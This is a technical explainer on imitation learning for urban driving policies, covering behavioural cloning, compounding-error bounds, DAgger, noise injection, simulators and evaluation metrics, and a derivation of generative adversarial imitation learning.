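# Adversarial imitation learning for urban driving, its safety limits, and counterfactual testing in simulators

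## Driving policies, demonstrations and simulators

Engineers usually divide an automated car's software into perception, which uses sensor data to find the road, vehicles and people, and planning, which decides where the car should go over the next few seconds. The planner may follow hand-written rules, or it may be a neural network fitted to data. Imitation learning is a family of methods for fitting the network to recordings of people driving. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form, trains it to copy the human's action in each recorded situation. Generative adversarial imitation learning trains the network in a simulator and rewards it whenever a second network classifies its driving as human. Both methods can handle ordinary city traffic. Their behaviour in situations that the recordings rarely contain is much less certain, and engineers study it largely in simulation, by rerunning an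 episode with one thing changed.

### A car, a crossing and a pedestrian

Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h approaches a crossing without traffic lights, where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. She may step out or wait. The car under study is called the ego vehicle, and all other road users are called traffic.

The state, written *s*, describes the scene at one instant. In Waymax (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator built from recorded city driving, the state holds the position, heading, speed and size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, the colours of the traffic lights, and the fixed layout of lanes and road edges. It does not include pedestrians' intentions. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ego vehicle must infer these from how pedestrians move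 and from the setting. Strictly, the ego vehicle acts on an observation, which is a partial view of the state, but many papers write *s* for both.

The action, *a*, is what the car does next. It can be a steering angle and an acceleration, or a displacement. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, used a displacement for a planner they trained at the robotaxi company Waymo. The action is the change in the car's state, so its next state is *s* + *a*. Their recordings have fifteen steps a second, so at 30 km/h the car moves a little over half a metre per step.

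A policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. When the car is near the kerb, for example, it might assign a probability of 0.8 to slowing down and 0.2 to holding speed. The policy usually also needs a destination, because a camera image of a junction doesn't show whether the car should turn left. Hawke, Shen and colleagues (2019) therefore gave their network a route command along with the images in *Urban Driving with Conditional Imitation Learning*.

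Running a policy until the episode ends produces a trajectory of states and actions, *s*₀, *a*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁ and so on. A demonstration is a trajectory produced by an expert, normally a human driver. Bronstein and colleagues had ten million demonstrations, each ten seconds long, from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco.

The Markov decision process is the standard mathematical frame for all this. It consists of the set of states, the set of actions, a starting distribution *p*₀(*s*), a transition rule *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that gives the chance of each next state, a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) that scores each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This is why the state has to include speeds: from a position alone nobody could tell whether the pedestrian is standing still or already in mid-stride.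 The usual aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where

return = *r*(*s*₀, *a*₀) + γ *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + γ² *r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + …

Even a discount factor close to 1 can greatly reduce the weight of future collisions. With γ = 0.99 and fifteen steps a second, a collision ten seconds away has only about 0.22 times the weight of one now.

### Why imitate at all

Reinforcement learning searches for a high-return policy by trial and error, but someone must specify the reward *r*. For the crossing, *r* might start with points for progress and a penalty for hitting the pedestrian. But the car also should not frighten her, brake so hard that the passengers suffer, or sit at the kerb for a minute while she looks at her phone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear, comfort and effects on bystanders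 among the things a driving reward may have to combine into a single number. The people with a stake in that number differ from city to city.

Reward functions for driving are easy to get wrong. Suppose one gives a point per metre and deducts 100 points for a crash. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 500 − 100 = 400 points, while a car that stays parked scores none, so the function ranks the crash above staying parked. Knox and colleagues ran the same check on nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crash the higher score. They also calculated the crash rate at which each function would rate driving as no better than staying parked. (In the example above, raising the penalty to 10,000 points would put that threshold at one crash every ten kilometres.) Even the strictest function's threshold was about 2,000 times a rough estimate of the crash rate for a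 legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Only one of the nine came from a racing game, where road safety was not a goal.

That finding covers research practice up to 2021 and does not show that a workable reward cannot be designed. *CaRL* (2025) describes a policy trained on simple rewards that scored above 90 out of 100 on nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on real traffic, and outscored every other learned planner in its comparison. However, the benchmark score is itself a hand-written formula combining progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, so it remains open whether such a formula captures good driving.

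Imitation learning avoids the need for a formula that weighs safety against delay. A human driver who slows for a pedestrian has already made that trade-off, and the recording shows the choice. Recordings are also abundant. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo report, draws on roughly 500,000 hours of driving. A modest task can require far less. Hawke and colleagues collected about 30 hours over six months from drivers who were given no particular instructions, and tested the resulting policies over 35 km of European city streets. Most driving recorded this way shows a car going nearly straight in the middle of its lane, so the researchers had to reweight the data to make turns and changes of speed count for more.

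The idea goes back to ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on human driving. Two years later, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, he trained a network on live camera images paired with a human driver's steering. After about five minutes of this training, the network could drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour.

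### Open loop and closed loop

Suppose the human driver in a recording brakes for a pedestrian, and a trained policy would brake just as hard but half a second later. An open-loop test measures the difference between the policy's action and the human's in each recorded state. The next state always comes from the recording, whatever the policy chooses, so the late braking appears as an error in seven or eight frames, after which the policy and the human agree again. In a closed-loop test, the policy's action determines the next state. The delay carries the car about four metres further, so it stops four metres closer to the pedestrian or hits her. Behavioural cloning trains a policy in open loop, while adversarial imitation trains it in closed loop.

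Open-loop tests are popular because they need few resources and are exactly repeatable, but they can miss large differences in how models drive. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) showed that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven planners and found a rank correlation of −0.36 (p = 0.43) between distance from the human's path and closed-loop driving score. UniAD, the planner closest to the human path, had the second-worst driving score. The correlation has the expected sign, with less error going with better driving, and seven planners are too few to rule out a moderate link. Still, these results don't justify choosing a planner by its distance from the human path.

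Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that measuring distance from the recorded path penalises valid alternatives, such as stopping a little earlier for the pedestrian. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, scores a four-second plan against recorded traffic on collisions, staying in the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. Wang and colleagues found that its score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as closed-loop driving did, with a correlation of 0.90. But NAVSIM cannot test whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes, because it never puts the car where those mistakes would have led.

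### Who moves, and what the car receives

A closed-loop test needs a simulator to compute the next state. Simulators differ in how they move other road users and in what input they give the policy.

Under log replay, every road user except the ego vehicle repeats its recorded movements. If a pedestrian stepped out after three seconds in the recording, she steps out at the same moment in the simulation, even if the ego vehicle is by then directly in front of her. Replay is realistic while the ego vehicle stays near the recorded path, but it becomes less realistic the further the vehicle strays, and recorded cars may even drive straight into it.

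Reactive agents usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's acceleration from the gap and the difference in speed to the vehicle ahead. In Waymax, these agents keep to their recorded paths and change only their speed. In nuPlan, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the formula controls only vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists replay their recorded movements because their behaviour is "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A "reactive" test of the crossing can therefore include a pedestrian who does not react. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) object that these rule-based vehicles lack the variety of human drivers, and replace them with learned agents.

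Neither choice involves perception. Waymax and nuPlan's planning tests give the policy a list of objects that have already been detected. Sensor-level simulators produce images, so a policy can also fail because it missed a pedestrian against a dark hedge. CARLA, which Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released as open-source software, renders artificial towns with adjustable sensors and weather. Neural reconstruction starts from a real drive and fits a three-dimensional scene to the camera images. This once took hours of computing per clip, but NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) turns 10 to 20 seconds of multi-camera recording into a drivable scene in about a second and a half. Reconstruction works best near the original route. *FlowSim* (2026) notes that when the ego vehicle leaves that route, the simulator has to extrapolate views that no camera recorded.

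The categories overlap. A sensor-level simulator still has to move its pedestrians somehow, by replay, by rule or with a learned model.

### Measures of driving

Bronstein and colleagues score each ten-second segment with yes-or-no measures that are common in the field, with some variations. A collision occurs when the ego vehicle's bounding box, the rectangle around it on the map, overlaps another object's box at any step. The vehicle is off-road if its box leaves the drivable surface. A route failure occurs when the vehicle leaves the roads of its assigned route, though it may use any valid lane along them. A segment with none of these is a success.

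A parked car would pass all of that, so progress has to be measured too. Waymax uses the ratio

progress = (*d* − *d*_start) / (*d*_end − *d*_start)

where *d* is how far along the route the ego vehicle has got, and *d*_start and *d*_end mark where the human began and finished. A value above 1 means that the car went further than the human did.

When Bronstein and colleagues played back the human expert's driving on 82,198 test segments, 98.62 per cent counted as successes, and most of the failures were on the route measure. A policy's success rate is hard to interpret without this playback figure for comparison.

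These measures are also blunt. Passing 20 centimetres in front of the pedestrian at 30 km/h counts as a success, and hitting her counts the same as scraping a parked van at walking pace. Some benchmarks add time to collision, the time left before impact if everyone keeps moving as they are, which captures near misses. Others weight the type of accident. The CARLA driving score that Wang and colleagues used multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor for each offence: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. This score is a reasonable way to rank research prototypes but a very poor measure of whether a car is safe, because a policy that finishes every route and hits a pedestrian on one in ten still averages 95 out of 100.

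### Two jobs for an imitated driver

Besides steering the ego vehicle, a network trained on the same recordings can control the surrounding traffic while another planner is tested. Rahmani and colleagues treat these as separate uses of driver models. An ego policy should follow its route and avoid accidents, including those a human would have had, whereas a traffic agent should behave as people do, lapses included. The *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, a public contest for such agents, therefore compares the number of events such as collisions in simulation with the number in the recordings, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) explains. If one pedestrian in twenty steps out without looking, about one simulated pedestrian in twenty should do so too. If simulated pedestrians always waited, every planner tested with them would look better than it is.

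Bronstein and colleagues used imitation to train both the ego policy and the simulated agents around it. The agents came from a separately trained model, Symphony, which had learned through a similar mixture of adversarial imitation and behavioural cloning but had no route to follow, since its only task was to move realistically. These agents respond to the ego vehicle, but a gap in the recordings can affect both the policy and the test. If hardly anyone in the data steps into the road late, the ego policy gets little practice with that situation, and the simulated traffic will seldom test it.

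## Behavioural cloning and errors that compound

From *n* demonstrations of *T* steps each, behavioural cloning selects the policy under which the human's recorded actions are most probable:

maximise Σᵢ Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

where *i* runs over the demonstrations and *t* over the steps in each. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.8 to slowing near the kerb and 0.2 to holding speed. If the human slowed, that step adds log 0.8 = −0.22 to the sum. If the human held speed, it adds −1.61. A recorded action with a probability of only 0.01 would add −4.61, so confident mistakes weigh most. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, a common choice is a bell curve of fixed width centred on the network's output. Maximising the sum is then the same as minimising the squared difference between the network's angle and the human's.

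Behavioural cloning doesn't require a model of the road. The probability of a recorded trajectory is the product of a starting probability, the policy's action probabilities and the transition probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so the objective is ordinary maximum likelihood over trajectories, as Cao and Xie (2026) explain in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*. Engineers can therefore train a policy in open loop, from logs alone.

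### Covariate shift

A policy's driving determines which situations it meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write *d*_π for the distribution of states that a policy π visits, averaged over the *T* steps of an episode. Let π\* be the expert and ℓ(*s*, π) the policy's error in state *s*. Cloning minimises the first of these two averages, while the car's behaviour on the road depends on the second:

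error in training = average of ℓ(*s*, π) over *s* drawn from *d*_π\*

error in driving = average of ℓ(*s*, π) over *s* drawn from *d*_π

The difference between *d*_π\* and *d*_π is called covariate shift, "covariate" being a statistical term for an input. The right action in each state stays the same, and only the frequency of the states changes. The policy's own actions cause the shift here, whereas in many uses of machine learning it comes from outside, for instance when a company takes its cars to a new city.

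Suppose the drivers in the recordings start braking 20 metres before the pedestrian. A policy that brakes half a second late is still travelling at 30 km/h at 16 metres, a combination of speed and distance that the recordings hardly contain. The policy therefore has little data to base its next action on, and a bad action takes the car into a situation the recordings cover even less. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this as a feedback loop between the learner's actions and its inputs, and notes that it often creates a large gap between the policy's error on held-out data and its actual driving. Open-loop tests can miss the problem because their recordings also come from *d*_π\*. Pomerleau had already seen it with ALVINN. *ADAPS* (2019) quotes him as saying that the network needed examples of how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate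 driving.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much worse the shift can make a policy perform. Their proof, which Attia and Dayan (2018) set out in *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, assumes a deterministic expert and a cost between 0 and 1 at every step. *J*(π) is the expected total cost of policy π over *T* steps. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and εₜ is the same probability at step *t*.

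1. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do, so it stays in states that the expert visits. Let *p*ₜ be the probability that it gets through the first *t* steps without a mistake.
2. If there has been no mistake before step *t*, the expected cost of that step is at most the expert's cost plus *e*ₜ, the chance of a mistake now. If there has been one, assume the worst, a cost of 1. The total is then at most the sum over *t* of *p*ₜ₋₁ × (expert's cost + *e*ₜ) + (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁).
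3. The terms with the expert's cost add up to no more than *J*(π\*).
4. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is *p*ₜ₋₁*e*ₜ. This is at most εₜ, because εₜ also counts trajectories on which the policy would already have gone wrong. The chance of any mistake by step *t* is therefore at most ε₁ + … + εₜ.
5. So the extra cost at each step is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which cannot exceed *T*ε. Adding up *T* such steps gives

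*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 10, equivalent to ten completely bad steps. If each mistake affected only one step and the car then drove normally, the extra cost would grow linearly with the number of steps and would be *T*ε = 0.1.

The figure of 10 is somewhat high. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the chance of a first error at step *t* as ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and if every step from then on is wrong, the expected loss is about 4.9. Errors do persist like this in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input. One error makes all the following outputs wrong until a second error flips them back. The program would average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps if given correct inputs, but it averages 4.7 when running on its own outputs.

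A worst-case bound does not predict how a particular car will drive. The total cost can never exceed *T*, and with ε = 0.001 the bound reaches *T* at 1,000 steps, or about 67 seconds at fifteen steps a second. For any longer drive, the bound adds no information.

The second step of the proof is also far too pessimistic for most driving, because it assumes that the policy never drives competently again after one mistake. Ross and colleagues define *u* as the largest extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. They prove that a policy with error rate ε on the states it visits itself has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε. If the car drifts ten centimetres from the middle of its lane, *u* is small because a human can steer it back within a second or two, but if it is three metres from the pedestrian and still doing 30 km/h, no driver can stop in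 time and *u* is at its maximum.

The bound also depends on how an episode is scored. The quadratic bound counts bad steps. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks that either succeed or fail, so the cost of a whole episode cannot exceed 1 and the bound falls to *T*ε. In the example, the policy could spend up to ten steps in trouble on average, but its chance of getting into trouble at all is at most one in ten. The second figure is more useful for collisions per trip. However, an average error rate does not show where the errors occur. A policy with an error rate of 0.001 could be wrong every time a pedestrian steps into the road, if that happens in one time step out of a thousand.

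### When cloning avoids the penalty

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning only partly deserves the poor reputation the quadratic bound gave it. They bound the probability that the policy and the expert disagree anywhere in an episode, rather than counting mistakes step by step. That probability is the same whichever of the two is driving, because they pass through the same states until they first disagree. An error measured this way on the expert's recordings therefore carries over to the policy's own driving without growing.

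Let *R* be the range of the total reward for an episode and |Π| the number of policies among which the learner chooses. For a policy that maximises the log-likelihood, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

shortfall against the expert ≤ 8*R* log(2|Π|/δ) / *n*

The episode length *T* does not appear in this guarantee. If an episode is scored only as crash or no crash, *R* is 1, and episodes twice as long need no more demonstrations for the same guarantee. If every step earns up to one point, *R* equals *T* and the shortfall grows linearly. The older guarantee, for cloning that counts mismatched actions instead of using the log-likelihood, has an additional factor of *T*. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. After rescaling rewards to make long and short episodes comparable, they found that longer episodes did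 not make the clones worse.

The result requires that Π contain the expert's policy, that one network serve all steps, and that the expert be deterministic. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with *T* and the penalty returns. If the expert's action in a given state varies, the leading term shrinks only as 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. If there is also a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of *T*.

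### Why steering is harder than choosing from a list

Ross and Bagnell's bound and that of Foster and colleagues are also useful only if the policy can match the expert's action exactly. This is possible when the choice is between braking and holding speed. But a steering angle is a real number, and a prediction of 2.01 degrees where the human chose 2.00 counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner with *n* samples of a continuous function gets to within about 1/*n* of the right value and still misses it with probability 1. The error rate ε is then 1, so neither bound gives a useful guarantee.

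They also prove that errors can grow exponentially, even under conditions that look favourable. The expert is smooth and deterministic, and the system is stable, so the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially even without correction. The learner does not know the system's dynamics, and its policy must be smooth, depend only on the present state, and have either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. For any algorithm that produces such policies from recordings alone, there is a problem on which the error in driving after T steps is at least of the order of 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the expert's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

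A simplified version in one dimension shows the mechanism. Let *x* be a vehicle's distance from the line it should follow. In one kind of vehicle the next distance is 1.05*x* plus the correction, and in another it is −1.05*x* plus the correction. The expert always kept *x* at zero, so the recordings fit both vehicles equally well. A correction of −1.05*x* puts the first vehicle back on the line at once. In the second it multiplies the distance by 2.1 at every step. Any other smooth correction has a similar defect, and the best compromise still lets the distance grow by five per cent a step in one of the two. (In the full proof both vehicles would be stable if left alone, and the attempt to imitate the expert is what destabilises one of them.)

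Simchowitz and colleagues also tested their construction in an experiment. As training went on, the cloned network's error on held-out data fell, but its error in rollouts rose. Random actions did better than every learned policy they tried.

If the system is not stable by itself, the error in driving can exceed the error on the data by a factor of 2ᵀ, and no choice of policy avoids this if the learner has only the expert's recordings. This limit applies to offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. It does not apply to generative adversarial imitation learning with a simulator, where the policy practises and the training matches the states it visits to the human's. Plain cloning also works if the expert's own trajectories spread out enough around the usual path, in which case the factor grows only linearly with *T*.

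Designers can restore a finite list of actions by rounding each steering angle to the nearest of a fixed set of values. Foster and colleagues' analysis of log-likelihood cloning then applies, but more demonstrations do not remove the rounding error. Cao and Xie show that this error grows at most polynomially with *T* if the dynamics are stable and the policy's action probabilities change gradually with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that without such conditions, the rounding error can compound exponentially.

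### Which assumptions fit a car

City driving does not fully satisfy either set of assumptions. Steering and acceleration are continuous, which favours the pessimistic theory. Human drivers are not deterministic, since one may wait at a crossing where another goes. Π also probably contains no policy that matches the human, because drivers respond to glances and gestures that are missing from a list of positions and speeds.

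Stability depends on what the policy controls. Suppose it sets the steering angle and the car points one degree away from the direction of its lane. At 30 km/h the car drifts about 15 centimetres sideways every second until something corrects it. This error grows linearly rather than exponentially, but in a stable system it would shrink. In the planner that Bronstein and colleagues trained, where the next state is *s* + *a*, a sideways offset stays the same until a later action removes it. A designer can instead let the policy choose target positions and have a separate fast controller steer towards them. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that robot arms often work this way, and that the controller stabilises the system that the policy acts on.

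Two other facts make exponential growth less likely for the car's own motion. First, engineers know how cars respond to steering, and Simchowitz and colleagues' result applies to a learner that doesn't know the dynamics. A learner that did could consider only policies that keep the car stable. Second, human drivers wander a little within their lanes and correct themselves, so the data has some of the spread that cloning needs. The factor of 1.05ᵀ comes from a system built to be difficult and therefore doesn't predict how errors grow in lane keeping. Neither fact helps much at the crossing, because nobody has an equally good model of how a pedestrian will react to a car that brakes late, and few recordings show a driver arriving too fast and recovering.

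### Asking the expert again

Several algorithms bring the expert back during training to correct the policy. Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to improve on earlier methods of this kind, and in 2018 Attia and Dayan called it the most common of them. DAgger trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it drive. The expert then gives the action he or she would have taken in each state the policy reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. In early rounds the expert can take over for a fraction of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with hopeless situations. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, at least one of the policies has an extra cost of at most *uT*ε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on the states from all the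 rounds.

Ross and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with DAgger in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. The cloned policy kept falling off no matter how many laps the human demonstrated, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. The policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had always jumped from further away and so never showed how to get free. DAgger added such examples to the training data.

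Collecting these labels on a real car means letting a half-trained policy drive into trouble. A simulator removes the danger but still requires the labelling, which *ADAPS* describes as inefficient and open to errors of judgement. The benefit is also uncertain. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, in the worst case, even constant access to an expert gives no improvement over cloning. Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for policies that use one network throughout, but note that their theory may miss practical difficulties, such as a network that cannot represent the expert. Labels are also of little use for situations that the expert could not have recovered from.

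### Inventing the recoveries

ChauffeurNet, a planner that Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale described at Waymo in 2018, used artificial recoveries instead. They had found that 30 million recorded examples were not enough for plain cloning, so they displaced the car partway along recorded trajectories and fitted a smooth path back to the original route. The network could then learn from corrections that no driver had made. When an altered path hit another vehicle or left the road, the training added a penalty for doing so.

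This approach doesn't require an expert to be available and puts nobody at risk. But the corrections come from a curve-fitting routine and may differ from what a driver would do. The other road users in an altered scene still move as they did in the recording. The designer must also decide how heavily to penalise collisions relative to deviations from the human's path, which brings back a small part of the reward-design problem that imitation otherwise avoids.

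### Committing to several actions, or disturbing the expert

Zhang and colleagues analysed two remedies that were already common in robotics. The first, action chunking, has the policy predict a sequence of actions and carry them out before it observes the state again. In a stable system, small errors fade during each chunk, whereas a flawed policy that reacts at every step can keep amplifying them. They prove that with sufficiently long chunks, the error in driving stays within a constant factor of the error on the expert's data, whatever the length of the episode. The chunks can be fairly short, since the necessary length grows only with the logarithm of the system's constants. For chunking to help, the policy has to carry out the predicted actions without replanning. In a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply.

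A car that ignores new information for half a second at 30 km/h travels four metres without reacting to a pedestrian who has just stepped out. A separate controller can keep the car on its planned path during the chunk, but the plan will be out of date. The guarantee also fails if the system is not stable, and Zhang and colleagues say that chunking does not solve every case.

The other remedy changes the data and works for unstable systems too, provided that the dynamics are smooth and the expert can recover from small disturbances. While the expert drives, a device adds random noise to the executed actions, but the recording keeps the expert's intended action. If the noise pushes the car slightly to the left, the data show the expert steering back to the right. One round of collection is enough, and it can happen before any policy has failed. Some demonstrations have to be free of noise,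 because the noise also shifts the average path, and a policy trained only on noisy demonstrations would learn the shifted path. On a simulated running robot, this method performed about as well as methods that go back to the expert repeatedly, and on a simulated humanoid, DAgger could do worse.

A safety driver could try this with slight steering noise on an empty test track. Randomly changing the braking in front of a real pedestrian would be unacceptable, so that part of the data would have to come from people driving in a simulator. The noise must also stay small for the theory to hold. A policy can learn from small noise to correct a drift of a few centimetres, but such noise will produce few examples of a car that is 16 metres from the crossing and has not started braking.

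## How generative adversarial imitation learning works

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the policy make mistakes in a simulator, whereas the remedies above give it more examples of how to recover from them. Training changes the policy until the situations it meets, and its actions in them, occur about as often as in the human recordings. The method needs no further help from the expert, but it needs a simulator as well as the recordings.

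### Matching where the car goes as well as what it does

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, built the method on the occupancy measure, which gives the frequency of each combination of state and action under a policy:

ρ_π(*s*, *a*) = π(*a* | *s*) × Σₜ γᵗ *P*(*s*ₜ = *s* | π)

The sum adds the chances of being in state *s* at each time step, discounting later steps by γ. Many papers also multiply by 1 − γ so that the values add up to 1. A value of 0.02 then means the car spends two per cent of its discounted time in that state taking that action.

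A policy's expected return is the sum of ρ_π(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*) over all states and actions. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same return under every reward function, including the unwritten one that a human driver follows. Each occupancy measure also belongs to only one policy, because dividing ρ(*s*, *a*) by the total for state *s* gives π(*a* | *s*). A perfect copy of the human's actions would therefore match the human's occupancy measure. In practice, imitation is always imperfect, so the policy that best copies the human's actions may not be the one that best matches the human's occupancy measure.

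Suppose the human drivers are still doing 30 km/h at 16 metres from the crossing in 0.1 per cent of all time steps, while a policy that brakes late is in that state in 2 per cent of them. Once there, both brake hard. Behavioural cloning finds no error in this state, since the actions agree, but the occupancy measures differ by a factor of twenty. The policy can only remove that difference by braking earlier. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, split the comparison into two factors:

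ρ_π\*(*s*, *a*) / ρ_π(*s*, *a*) = [π\*(*a* | *s*) / π(*a* | *s*)] × [*d*_π\*(*s*) / *d*_π(*s*)]

In the example, the ratio of action probabilities is 1 and the ratio of state frequencies is 0.05. Behavioral cloning optimizes only the action probabilities.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to a classifier

Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for finding a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. They expressed the problem using a cost *c*(*s*, *a*), the negative of the reward. E_π[*c*] is the expected discounted total cost of driving with policy π.

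1. The aim is to find a cost function under which the human does better than any other policy. For each candidate *c*, find the policy that competes best with the human, and then choose the *c* that favours the human most:

   max over *c* of { min over π of (E_π[*c*] − *H*(π)) − E_π\*[*c*] − ψ(*c*) }

*H*(π) is the policy's entropy, which is larger when its actions are less predictable. It selects one policy when several have the same cost. ψ(*c*) is a penalty that stops the cost function from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset.

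2. Reinforcement learning on the resulting cost function then gives the imitating policy. This is slow, because every candidate *c* needs its own round of reinforcement learning. But the expression is convex in the occupancy measure and concave in *c*, so the minimum and maximum can change places. The policy that results from both stages together solves a single problem:

   min over π of { max over *c* of (E_π[*c*] − E_π\*[*c*] − ψ(*c*)) − *H*(π) }

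3. E_π[*c*] − E_π\*[*c*] is the sum of (ρ_π − ρ_π\*) × *c* over all states and actions, so the inner maximum measures the gap between the two occupancy measures. Without the penalty, *c* could magnify any difference without limit, and only an exact match would do. That is useless in practice, since most combinations of state and action never appear in a finite set of recordings and an exact match would forbid them all.

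4. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a ψ that allows only negative costs and equals the average of −*c* − log(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's data. When this goes into the formula, the two terms with the expert's *c* cancel and leave E_π[*c*] + E_π\*[log(1 − eᶜ)]. Writing *c* as log(1 − *D*), with *D* between 0 and 1, gives

   min over π, max over *D* of { E_π\*[log *D*(*s*, *a*)] + E_π[log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*))] − λ*H*(π) }

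The maximum over *D* is the standard objective for training a classifier, called the discriminator, to output 1 for the human's state-action pairs and 0 for the policy's. The number λ sets the weight of the entropy, and Ho and Ermon set it to zero in all but one of their tasks. The method is named after generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training a generator against a discriminator in the same way.

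For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator is

*D*(*s*, *a*) = ρ_π\*(*s*, *a*) / (ρ_π\*(*s*, *a*) + ρ_π(*s*, *a*))

For the car still doing 30 km/h at 16 metres, this is 0.001 / 0.021, or about 0.05. With the best discriminator, the objective is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from constants and the entropy term. This divergence is the average distance of two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero if the distributions are identical, in which case *D* is 0.5 everywhere, and it cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

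Here a discriminator output near 1 means "expert". *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (Kuefler, Morton and colleagues, 2017) uses the same convention, but in Ho and Ermon's paper an output near 1 means "policy" and the cost is log *D*. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues warn about this in a footnote to *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021). Combining a reward formula from one convention with a discriminator from the other rewards the policy for its least human behaviour.

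### One training cycle

Kuefler and colleagues trained highway drivers in this way. Each cycle has four steps.

1. The current policy drives a batch of episodes in the simulator. In their set-up, an episode starts from a recorded moment and lasts up to 100 steps of a tenth of a second.
2. The discriminator trains on human pairs with the label 1 and pairs from the new rollouts with the label 0.
3. Each pair from the rollouts receives the surrogate reward −log(1 − *D*(*s*, *a*)), which stands in for the unknown reward of the human driver.
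4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes actions more probable if high total rewards followed them. Ho and Ermon and Kuefler and colleagues all used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The updated policy then drives new episodes, because the old ones no longer reflect how it drives. The table gives the surrogate reward for three discriminator outputs, along with two alternatives from other methods. The second column assumes the best possible discriminator.

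| *D* | Frequency in human driving relative to the policy's | −log(1 − *D*) | log *D* | log *D* − log(1 − *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | one ninth | 0.105 | −2.303 | −2.197 |
| 0.5 | equal | 0.693 | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 | nine times | 2.303 | −0.105 | 2.197 |

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, so an action's value also depends on what follows it. Suppose holding speed at 20 metres looks only slightly unusual, with *D* = 0.4 and a reward of 0.51, but leads to nine steps with *D* = 0.05 and a reward of 0.05 each. The total is about 0.97. Slowing at 20 metres and staying at *D* = 0.5 for all ten steps gives a total of 6.9. The policy learns to brake earlier without anyone labelling the moment it went wrong.

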